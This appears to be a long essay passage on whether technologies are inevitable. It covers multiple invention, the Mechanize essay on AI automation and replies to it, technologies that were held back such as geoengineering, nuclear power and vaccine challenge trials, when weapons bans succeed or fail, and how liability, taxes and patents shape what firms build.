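A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each possible invention attracts a random number of independent, successful inventors, averaging 0.89 (a Poisson distribution). Of the inventions that somebody makes, 38 per cent will have more than one inventor, as in Potter's data. But 41 per cent of all possible inventions will have no inventor, so they will never appear on a list of inventions.

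The true share of missed inventions could be lower, because one person's success discourages others who would have succeeded a little later. It could also be higher, because obscure problems attract fewer people than famous ones. Either way, many inventions can have several independent inventors while many others are missed. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's finding that inventors look almost interchangeable, and takes it as a sign that inventions are inevitable. But if chance determines which inventor succeeds, it is also possible that none will.

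Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a later project in which Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate how early people could have made each of a wide range of inventions. Most arrived fairly soon after they became possible. Powered flight needed a light, strong engine, which existed by about 1880, so the Wright brothers were only a decade or two late in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, came quite late. The estimates are rough because they are a language model's judgements. The project also covers only things that have been invented, so it omits the longest delays, those that haven't ended yet.

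Anaesthesia shows that several people can independently arrive at an invention long after it first became possible. Chemists had known of ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but almost nobody followed this up for decades. Then, between 1842 and 1846, three Americans, Crawford Long, Horace Wells and William Morton, separately began to use ether or nitrous oxide on patients. Their near-simultaneous success shows that several people were ready to make the invention in the 1840s, but people might have been ready forty years earlier.

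A determinist can reply that some condition must have been missing until the 1840s. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* suggests that an invention's absence needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and had a market. This rule is sensible but easy to abuse. If "no market" can include doctors who see no need to spare their patients pain, then the preconditions for an invention include people's attitudes, which can change.

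### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. According to this conjecture, humanity will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless research and development effectively stop.

The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all switch an electric current, so any one of them would have given humanity that capability. The words "important" and "basic" exclude trivial gadgets. Because of its opening condition, the conjecture does not apply to a world in which a catastrophe, or a lasting worldwide decision, has ended research.

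Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds that nobody can build everything that is possible. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while matter and time are finite, so even some fairly simple machines will never exist. He finds this objection uninteresting and asks instead whether an advanced civilisation has every significant capability or could achieve it if it wanted to. This version of the conjecture is easier to defend but less frightening, because a civilisation that could build a doomsday weapon and never did would satisfy it. But he notes that an individual or small group may want the weapon, and that technical abilities tend to become easier and more widespread.

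One of his examples is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. Babbage designed it in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although craftsmen of his own time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. The machine eventually arrived, as the conjecture predicts, but about 170 years late and long after electronic computers had made it obsolete.

The conjecture is very hard to test because it has no deadline. Every new technology counts in its favour. If a technology hasn't been invented, it may just need more time, so even a thousand years without some dangerous weapon would not refute the conjecture. It also gives a government little guidance, since it is consistent with the weapon appearing next year or in the year 12000. Sandberg doesn't treat it as a law of nature. He thinks the possibility of world-ending technologies is a good reason to try to prevent the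 conjecture from coming true.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues apply this very long-run idea to the coming decades in the fullest recent case for inevitability, an essay in which they call the future of AI "already written". Their argument has four steps.

They first argue that people discover technologies rather than choose them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as a telescope depends on ground lenses, and once the requirements are met, invention follows quickly. They cite inventions that different people made independently, such as the process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each found in 1886. Their modern example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. From the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train such a model had existed only since about 2020.

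Barnett and colleagues then argue that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They next argue that bans cannot stop a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, and support this by contrasting nuclear weapons with nuclear power. Finally, they apply the argument to AI. They expect machines that replace workers to outcompete machines that help workers in nearly every job, and conclude that full automation will follow whatever anyone prefers. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only the room she is in, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

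The founders of Mechanize have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their company aims to automate work, and their essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago argues that skilled AI researchers are scarce and that the company therefore needs them to believe refusing would be pointless. The founders' interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and they may have held these views before they started the company.

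Multiples are better evidence that a technology would be invented anyway than that it would be used to automate work. Hall and Héroult found the same process independently, but this doesn't show that a robot cleaner will be cheaper than a person with good tools, which depends on future costs, wages and laws. GPT-4 is also a single case, and it needed more than computing power. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. With different choices, the gap might have been five or ten years instead of two.

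A different problem with the Aztec comparison is that there are very few independent trials. Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged ideas for thousands of years, so the Old World and the Americas are close to a sample of two. Barnett and colleagues also list mainly similarities, though the Spanish arrived with ocean-going ships, steel and guns, which the Aztecs lacked.

### Replies to the essay

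Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He rejects the usual explanation, that they had no animals that could pull a cart, because people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and the Incas had llamas, which can pull carts.

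The draught-animal explanation is stronger than Drago allows. Llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from Mexico, and are far weaker than oxen. Without oxen or horses, wheels were much less useful. The lack of wheelbarrows isn't strange either, since Europeans seem to have used carts for more than four thousand years before they adopted the wheelbarrow in the Middle Ages. But this defence makes the use of a technology depend on local conditions, and it makes the wheelbarrow another example of a cheap and useful device that people who knew about wheels overlooked for a very long time.

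Drago also says that the inevitability claim is unfalsifiable. A determinist can say that a society lacking a technology needs more time, or that a technology people have successfully held back never had a decisive advantage. The essay's treatment of human cloning fits this description. Barnett and colleagues say that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They may be right, but the claim would be more convincing if they had said beforehand how large an advantage must be and how quickly it must come. With that threshold and a date, the claim could be tested.

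Another objection is that a few people and moments have an enormous effect on history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war. This is good evidence that the future of civilisation isn't fixed, but weaker evidence that the course of invention isn't. Cases where several people independently invented the same thing suggest that an inventor is easier to replace than an officer in a crisis that lasts a few minutes. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war without changing which technologies people would later invent.

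Jan Kulveit objects that the essay leaves out collective agency. Humanity is poorly coordinated today, but it could get better at acting on shared intentions, and then it could choose which possible technologies to pursue. Kulveit is right that past failures to coordinate don't prove that coordination is impossible. But he offers little evidence that it will improve quickly enough to matter for AI, and he describes the outcome as a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to automate all labour. In the discussion, Matthew Barnett mostly defended speed on moral grounds, saying that faster AI could bring medical advances that save billions of lives. If that is the real reason to hurry, the case for speed depends on AI's benefits and risks, and inevitability adds little to it.

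Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of determinism. He thinks the way a society produces things does much to shape it, and that societies that farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal than those that used hoes. But he objects to the Mechanize essay, in which Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. He points out that a lot of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers far above the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. He gives the Amish, who still live without much modern technology, as a human example.

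The Amish show that a community can refuse a technology its neighbours use, but the American state that protects them has not refused it. Keller's other example, the British Empire, is better. He thinks Britain was bound to lose it, yet the United States fought a war for independence, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Independence isn't an invention, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that people who can predict an outcome may still know little about how it will happen.

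### The length of time and the order of arrival

Allan Dafoe's suggestion that determinism works better over long periods and large areas fits the numbers on rediscovery. Suppose the only person working on an idea gives it up, and each year after that there is a fixed chance that somebody else completes it. The table shows the chance that someone will have completed it after 5, 20 and 100 years. Clancy uses a yearly chance of 2 to 3 per cent for ordinary papers and, as an illustration, 10 per cent for important ones. He mentions 0.1 per cent as a possible rate if independent discovery is much rarer than those studies suggest.

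| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Even an ordinary idea looks almost inevitable over a century, but an important one will probably not be discovered within five years. The yearly chance of discovery is higher for the whole world than for one country or firm. In practice, this chance also changes over time, rising as tools get cheaper or falling as researchers move to other subjects.

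The order in which technologies arrive can affect the risk of catastrophe even if all of them arrive in the end. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year without a defence and a 0.1 per cent risk with one. If the defence comes twenty years after the danger, the risk over those twenty years is about 18 per cent. If the defence is ready first, the risk over the same period is about 2 per cent.

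Some technologies have to be invented in a certain order. Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a flying machine would need a motor that was powerful for its weight, and no amount of money could have produced the aeroplane before such an engine existed. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and Sandberg thinks their order is largely a matter of chance. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. People in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549 and perhaps centuries earlier. If Europeans had known how to prevent such diseases before they crossed the Atlantic, the epidemics that devastated the Americas might not have happened.

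A technology that arrives early can also change what comes later, because it attracts investment, sets technical standards and shapes the law. Drago applies this to AI, arguing that companies have a strong reason to make tools that help workers while workers still earn enough to buy them. If machines replace most workers first, that market may shrink before the tools are good enough to compete, and the tools may never catch up.

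Changing the order may be harder than these examples suggest, because one technology often creates the reason to fund another. Sandberg also imagines a world in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons, so that some people might have been living away from Earth by the time nuclear war became possible. But governments funded many of the large rockets of the 1950s to carry nuclear warheads. Without the bomb, they would have had much less reason to build such rockets.

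## Profitable technologies that were held back, and bans that failed

If the inevitability claim is right, a feasible, profitable technology should not stay unused for long. The research group AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples, which it calls resisted technological temptations. In these cases, someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases for the group: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' index, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, lists eleven other plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

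### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would have a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, or 100 to 10,000 times the direct cost. Side effects, such as lower solar power output and possibly slower crop growth, might cost another $100 billion a year or less.

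Most of this benefit would go to people who didn't pay for it. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would have a net gain of roughly $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company might want to save its market from climate policy, but he thinks its gain would be marginal because it could face a backlash and lose access to important customers.

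The estimate for a large country may be much too low. Heninger based it on what governments spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it, rather than on the damage that warming will do to them. By his own global figures, a country that suffers 5 per cent of the world's climate damage would gain $50 billion to $500 billion a year by mid-century.

Scientists themselves held back most of the early research on solar geoengineering. Before 2006 they treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then the Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued in a journal that the idea deserved study, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments have been harder to carry out. A Harvard team planned to test its equipment on a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. The Swedish Space Corporation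 called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Heninger finds two other explanations incomplete. The first is that governments fear geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but he replies that present efforts are hardly rational anyway. The second is that no international body exists to govern geoengineering, but he argues that large countries often pursue their interests when international law is unclear. He thinks the main obstacle is that governments will not use a method whose risks nobody has measured, while opponents stop the experiments that would measure them.

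All these figures are rough, and those in the trillions depend on the method working and preventing most of the damage from warming. Heninger also says that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but this is hard to reconcile with his view that researchers have not yet done the work needed to show that the risks are small. Some governments may doubt that they would benefit.

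### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has existed since the 1950s, so the restraint here is on how widely countries use it. After the oil crisis of 1973, France built enough reactors to supply 70 per cent of its electricity. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* counts more than 400 reactors operating worldwide and more than 60 under construction, though none of those under construction were in the United States at the time of publication.

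Heninger's nuclear study, from the same AI Impacts series, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares France with three countries that held back. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. In Germany, protests against one plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement, and after Fukushima Angela Merkel's government decided to close every reactor. The last ones shut in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators tightened safety rules and costs rose. The only reactors completed there whose construction began after 1978 are two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

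Utilities, their customers and people who breathe coal smoke could all have gained from more American reactors. Heninger supposes that 20 per cent of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switched from coal to nuclear power that cost $20 less per megawatt-hour. This would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save close to nothing directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths. Between 2010 and 2022 coal fell from 45 to 20 per cent of American electricity while gas rose from 24 to 40 per cent, so gas is now the more realistic comparison and the incentive to build reactors is weaker.

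The $20 saving is also hypothetical. One of Heninger's two ways of arriving at it assumes that, under different rules, Americans could build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans, whose reported costs are about a quarter as high. The Korean utility supplied those figures without an independent audit.

The German estimate is firmer because it concerns reactors that already existed. Heninger cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who calculated the effects of closing half the country's nuclear plants. The closures added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage, and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. Avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was worth $0.2 billion a year. The usual figure for Italy, more than €50 billion in total, deserves less trust because it comes from a government that wanted to bring nuclear power back.

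### Did regulation make American reactors ten times more expensive?

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the three cases, says that safety oversight made American reactors ten times as expensive to build. This seems to be a loose version of a figure in Heninger's study, which says that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger's figure covers cost increases from all causes, not just safety oversight.

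Most attempts to isolate the effect of regulation give a much smaller number. The Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports the same ninefold rise, but cites a 1980 study which found that new regulation raised costs by 176 per cent, nearly tripling them, between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Other causes would have to have roughly tripled the cost again to produce a ninefold rise. The study does not cover exactly the same period as the ninefold rise, so regulation may have contributed somewhat more than this comparison suggests.

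*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, makes the strongest case against the regulators. It identifies two sudden jumps in cost. New plants cost about 25 per cent more after a 1971 court ruling that reactors needed full environmental reviews. The second jump followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Even if regulation caused all of both jumps, together they multiplied costs by about 3.5. The Breakthrough Institute also accepts that wages, materials and a lack of standard designs contributed.

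*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of one standard reactor design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Regulation probably contributed, because rules often changed during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But in a survey at the time, workers also blamed missing tools and materials, which had little to do with safety rules.

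Eash-Gates and colleagues then modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, and attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to direct interference for safety reasons. The Institute for Progress applies this figure to whole plants, but the modelled costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. Even for the containment building, 30 per cent is a minimum, because safety also influenced its redesign.

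Together, these studies suggest that regulation roughly tripled the cost of building reactors in the United States, with a wide margin of error. That may well have been enough to stop utilities from ordering them, but the evidence does not support a tenfold increase.

AI Impacts also argues that building fewer reactors kept costs high, because industries usually learn to produce things more cheaply as they make more of them. American experience gives this limited support. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four standard designs they followed as companies built more plants. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. More practice might have lowered costs under stable rules, but it did not do so while the rules kept changing.

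### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the campaign group 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who wanted to take part in such trials. Yet the first Covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

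Heninger, who studied these trials for AI Impacts (2023), attributes the delay largely to the ethics boards that review medical research. Congress created the American boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board can expect public disgrace if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for delaying a trial that would have saved thousands of lives. Researchers cannot appeal its decisions, and its members do not share in the profits from a successful drug.

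The drug companies' incentive to release a vaccine early is less clear. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by releasing one two months earlier. The AI Impacts summary questions this because demand for vaccines was not changing very quickly. A company that sells the same doses two months later loses much less than its customers do.

The estimates of time and lives are the weakest in the three studies. Heninger's main estimate is that challenge trials would have saved two months. He assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, about six months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But he also says preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at least eight. Eight months of preparation and two of testing would have ended in November 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results anyway.

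He also describes a riskier plan to skip the preparation and expose volunteers directly to sick patients. This might have saved six months, but he calls it very speculative because factories might not have produced the vaccine any sooner.

Heninger uses two methods to calculate how many American lives a two-month gain would have saved. Spreading the deaths evenly over the pandemic gives 90,000 to 110,000, while comparing the years before and after vaccination gives about 20,000. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a separate estimate that the trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Both ends of that range equal 720,000 years of life a month, so the range reflects only uncertainty about how much sooner approval would have come.

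Challenge trials are still standard for several diseases, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls them indispensable to the development of the R21 malaria vaccine. A later analysis, *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically*, judged the risks clearly acceptable for eligible volunteers. The caution of 2020 may therefore have been a mistake, but it is still evidence that an institution can delay something valuable during an emergency, when the pressure to go ahead is strongest.

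### A longer list of abandoned technologies

Three case studies cannot show how common restraint is. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases and describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He looked for technologies that seemed strategically promising, and often inevitable, but were delayed, abandoned or never built. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

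Maas presented the collection as work in progress and said that many cases needed further analysis. The essay gives most of its twenty or so examples only a clause each, and not all of them are cases of restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody thought of it. The American military did carry out Project Westford, putting hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. It gave up the idea afterwards, when communications satellites did the job better.

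Maas searched specifically for cases of restraint, so his list can't be used to estimate what share of tempting technologies people turn down. But he argues that it probably misses many cases, because rejected weapons are easier to overlook than weapons that exist. The record of a rejected weapon may survive only in an archive, and historians may wrongly assume that the weapon could never have worked. Lists of famous inventions have a similar bias.

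He does not conclude that restraint on AI would be easy. Many of the abandoned technologies needed long development with no profitable products along the way, belonged to a single institution, or aroused public disgust. He thinks these features are weaker or missing in AI.

### Treaties and bans

Several treaties have banned weapons before they became useful. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to prolong the monsoon over enemy supply routes, with doubtful results. A 1977 convention then banned the hostile use of weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. In his work on the order of inventions, Anders Sandberg notes that militarily useful weather control still does not exist. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use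 on the battlefield. According to Sandberg, interest in such weapons seems low, although armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors.

Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. The technique has since improved, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but no cloned human has been confirmed. Sandberg thinks the bans have held simply because very few people want a clone.

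Governments have done much worse at controlling encryption, which scrambles messages so only the intended recipient can read them. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. But people could send a program abroad in seconds, and programmers avoided the rules by publishing their code in printed books, which they could export freely. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

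Decades of police work have not stopped people from making or using banned recreational drugs. Criminals have invented new drugs to get around the law, as well as a new way of making fentanyl. Scientists were the main people who obeyed the bans, and their research on the drugs fell drastically. Sandberg concludes from this that bans generally affect open research and legal business more than they affect the technology itself, because scientists need grants and companies fear lawsuits, while smugglers are already breaking the law.

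The worst failure was the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. This was another race based on a mistake, because the United States had renounced these weapons in 1969.

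### When bans hold

According to Sandberg, bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. The table applies these conditions to several cases.

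| Case | Facilities | Demand | Point of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large, mostly visible | Strong | A few suppliers and powerful states | Slow spread |
| Human cloning | Small | Very low | Many governments | Ban has held |
| Online gambling in the US | Small | Strong | Banks and card companies | Market stayed small |
| Encryption exports | None beyond a computer | Strong | Many users and countries | Ban failed |
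| Recreational drugs | Small | Strong | Many producers and buyers | Ban failed |
| Soviet biological weapons | Large but disguised | Strong | The state that was cheating | Ban failed |

One favourable condition sometimes seems to be enough for a restriction to work. Anyone with a server can run a gambling site, and many Americans like to gamble, but a 2006 law stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. The Soviet bioweapons programme suggests that visibility matters more than size, since Biopreparat had dozens of sites and outsiders could not tell what went on inside them.

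These conditions summarize the past reasonably well, but Sandberg derived them from the same cases they explain. "Low demand" is especially hard to assess, because a successful ban can make a product look unwanted. Norms against human cloning, for example, may discourage people from asking for it.

He adds that no ban has been completely effective. This matters little for technologies like nuclear power. As AI Impacts points out, someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two plants about twice as bad as one. But if a single system or organism could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a ban that worked 95 per cent of the time might not be good enough.

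### Was the temptation real?

A defender of the inevitability claim can accept all these histories and still deny that anyone gave up a real profit. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because so much of the benefit would have gone to the public. The objection is strong for geoengineering, since no company can charge everyone who benefits from cooler weather, and fairly strong for vaccine trials. But anyone who makes it concedes that even a technology worth trillions of dollars to the world may not be profitable for its developer.

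Low demand explains well why cloning was held back, and it partly explains what happened to American nuclear power. The country's electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, but growth slowed after 1973, and utilities cancelled about a hundred reactor orders. Regulation was only one reason for the cancellations.

Neither objection applies to Germany, which closed reactors that were already running. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from construction, so a finished plant is cheap to run. The plants' owners also captured much of the return, and in 2021 the German government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in compensation. Germany therefore gave up a feasible and profitable technology, although it had enough other sources of power to avoid blackouts.

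Another reply is that restraint only delays a technology. American nuclear power, for example, may be about to return. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) describes fast approval and construction of reactors as a very high priority for the second Trump administration, and technology companies want the electricity for AI. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that delays and cost overruns have repeatedly disappointed such hopes since the 1950s. Even if this revival succeeds, it will have followed a 35-year gap between the last reactor starts of the 1970s and work on the new ones at Vogtle. The taboo on geoengineering research lasted about as long, from the first proposals in 1974 to Crutzen's essay. Such delays don't disprove the claim that a technology will exist one day, but they give people time to develop defences, alternatives or better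 rules.

### Substitutes and nuclear weapons

The best answer to the German case comes from Barnett and colleagues, who argue that Germany had substitutes because it could burn coal and gas. They consider nuclear weapons the real test, since these are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional weapons and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

The record of non-proliferation supports only part of this. Someone did build the bomb, and by the mid-1980s the two superpowers had more than 60,000 warheads between them. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Only ten countries have built their own bombs, including South Africa, which dismantled its small arsenal around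 1990. So at least two-thirds of these programmes ended without a weapon, although some never got far beyond discussion.

These countries had different reasons for stopping. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret work on a bomb. Other states lacked money or a serious enemy, or found enriched uranium and plutonium too hard to get. Sandberg thinks the system has depended more on political pressure than on law. A defender of the substitutes argument could say that an American promise of protection was a substitute for a bomb. That is a good point, but it means governments can create substitutes on purpose, even for a weapon that supposedly has none. Drago similarly argues that wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels until governments subsidised them.

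*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the system of treaties, inspections and export controls remarkably successful but says it has gradually been crumbling as China rises and the West declines. Limiting a weapon to nine countries would also give little protection if any one of them could destroy civilisation with it.

The nuclear record therefore fits a modified version of the Mechanize argument. It is very hard to prevent the first appearance of a weapon that gives an overwhelming advantage, especially during a war. Most countries that could build it later may still decide not to if other states protect them, pressure them and control the materials.

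### Three tests in progress

A ban's success or failure is easy to explain afterward. Three current disputes will show whether Sandberg's conditions can also predict it.

Private companies have entered solar geoengineering. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and a system for spreading them, and said it would deploy them only at the request of governments. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. Small releases will be hard to prevent because balloons are cheap and easy to launch. Cooling the whole planet would take a fleet of aircraft flying for years, visible to everyone, and a company would need a customer with billions of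 dollars to do it. By Sandberg's conditions, a ban on full deployment should be fairly easy to enforce against a company, but much harder against a large country that wanted to go ahead.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that any resulting child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. By late 2025 at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which had raised about $30 million, were working on embryo editing to prevent disease. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies had called for a ten-year moratorium on using the technique to create children, and Congress has for years barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it.

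Conditions are less favorable to these bans than to the bans on cloning. The work needs little more than a good laboratory and a fertility clinic, and a company can move to a country with looser rules. Demand is uncertain. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one instead. Parents who wanted a taller or cleverer child would not have as good a substitute, though nobody yet knows how to make those changes reliably. If demand grows, Sandberg's conditions imply that somebody will break the ban.

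Mirror bacteria are the case most favourable to restraint. Many molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They urged researchers not to create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of the 38 had previously worked towards creating mirror cells.

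They thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so no company yet has a product to defend. Demand is low because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without a living cell. Few laboratories have the necessary skills, so funders have some control, much as climate scientists had over geoengineering before 2006. But that control will weaken as synthetic biology gets cheaper, and a laboratory that could make the organism would look much like any other.

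## How governments and scientists can change what gets built

A government that doesn't want to ban a technology can make it less profitable, or make a safer alternative more profitable. A firm builds if aS, the benefit it captures, exceeds C + hH, its building cost plus its share of the expected harm. In the earlier example, where H was 200, the firm had a net gain of 3, which any one of the policies in the table would turn into a loss.

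| Policy | Term it changes | Change | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Gain of 3 |
| Stricter liability | h | 0.01 to 0.05 | Loss of 5 |
| A tax of 4 on the project | C | 5 to 9 | Loss of 1 |
| Less public research to draw on | C | 5 to 10 | Loss of 2 |
| Weaker patent protection | a | 0.10 to 0.06 | Loss of 1 |
| A subsidised substitute | S | 100 to 60 | Loss of 1 |

### Liability, taxes and patents

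Liability law raises h by letting victims sue. If h rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the amount the firm expects to pay for harm rises from 2 to 10, and its gain of 3 becomes a loss of 5. The firm, which probably knows its product best, then has a reason to estimate the harm beforehand, so the government doesn't have to.

Liability works much less well for rare disasters because there is a limit to what a firm can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 200 comes from a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 20,000, and the firm is worth 200. Its expected payment is at most 2, so h stays at 0.01. To raise h to 0.05, the government would have to make the firm hold 1,000 in assets or insurance. If the technology instead did 200 of damage for certain, the same firm could pay for all of it.

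Governments have also lowered h to get a technology they wanted. American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors while a single accident could ruin them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million and committed the government to cover $500 million of it.

A tax raises C. The government can collect it before anything goes wrong, so a firm can't escape it by going bankrupt, but officials have to estimate the harm in advance. Charging firms for harm can also stop good projects. If the harm in the example were 20 instead of 200, society would gain 75 from the technology. But a firm that had to pay for all the harm would spend 25 to earn 10, so it wouldn't build. Because innovators capture little of the benefit they create, a government that makes them pay for all the harm may also have to pay them for some of the benefit.

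Patents affect the share of the benefit that the firm captures (a). A 1998 European Union directive rules out patents on processes for cloning human beings, so a company that developed such a process could not use a patent to stop competitors from copying it. Governments can also keep inventions secret. American law has allowed secrecy orders on sensitive patent applications since 1952, and Sandberg cites evidence that these orders reduced later invention and commercial use, even after officials lifted them.

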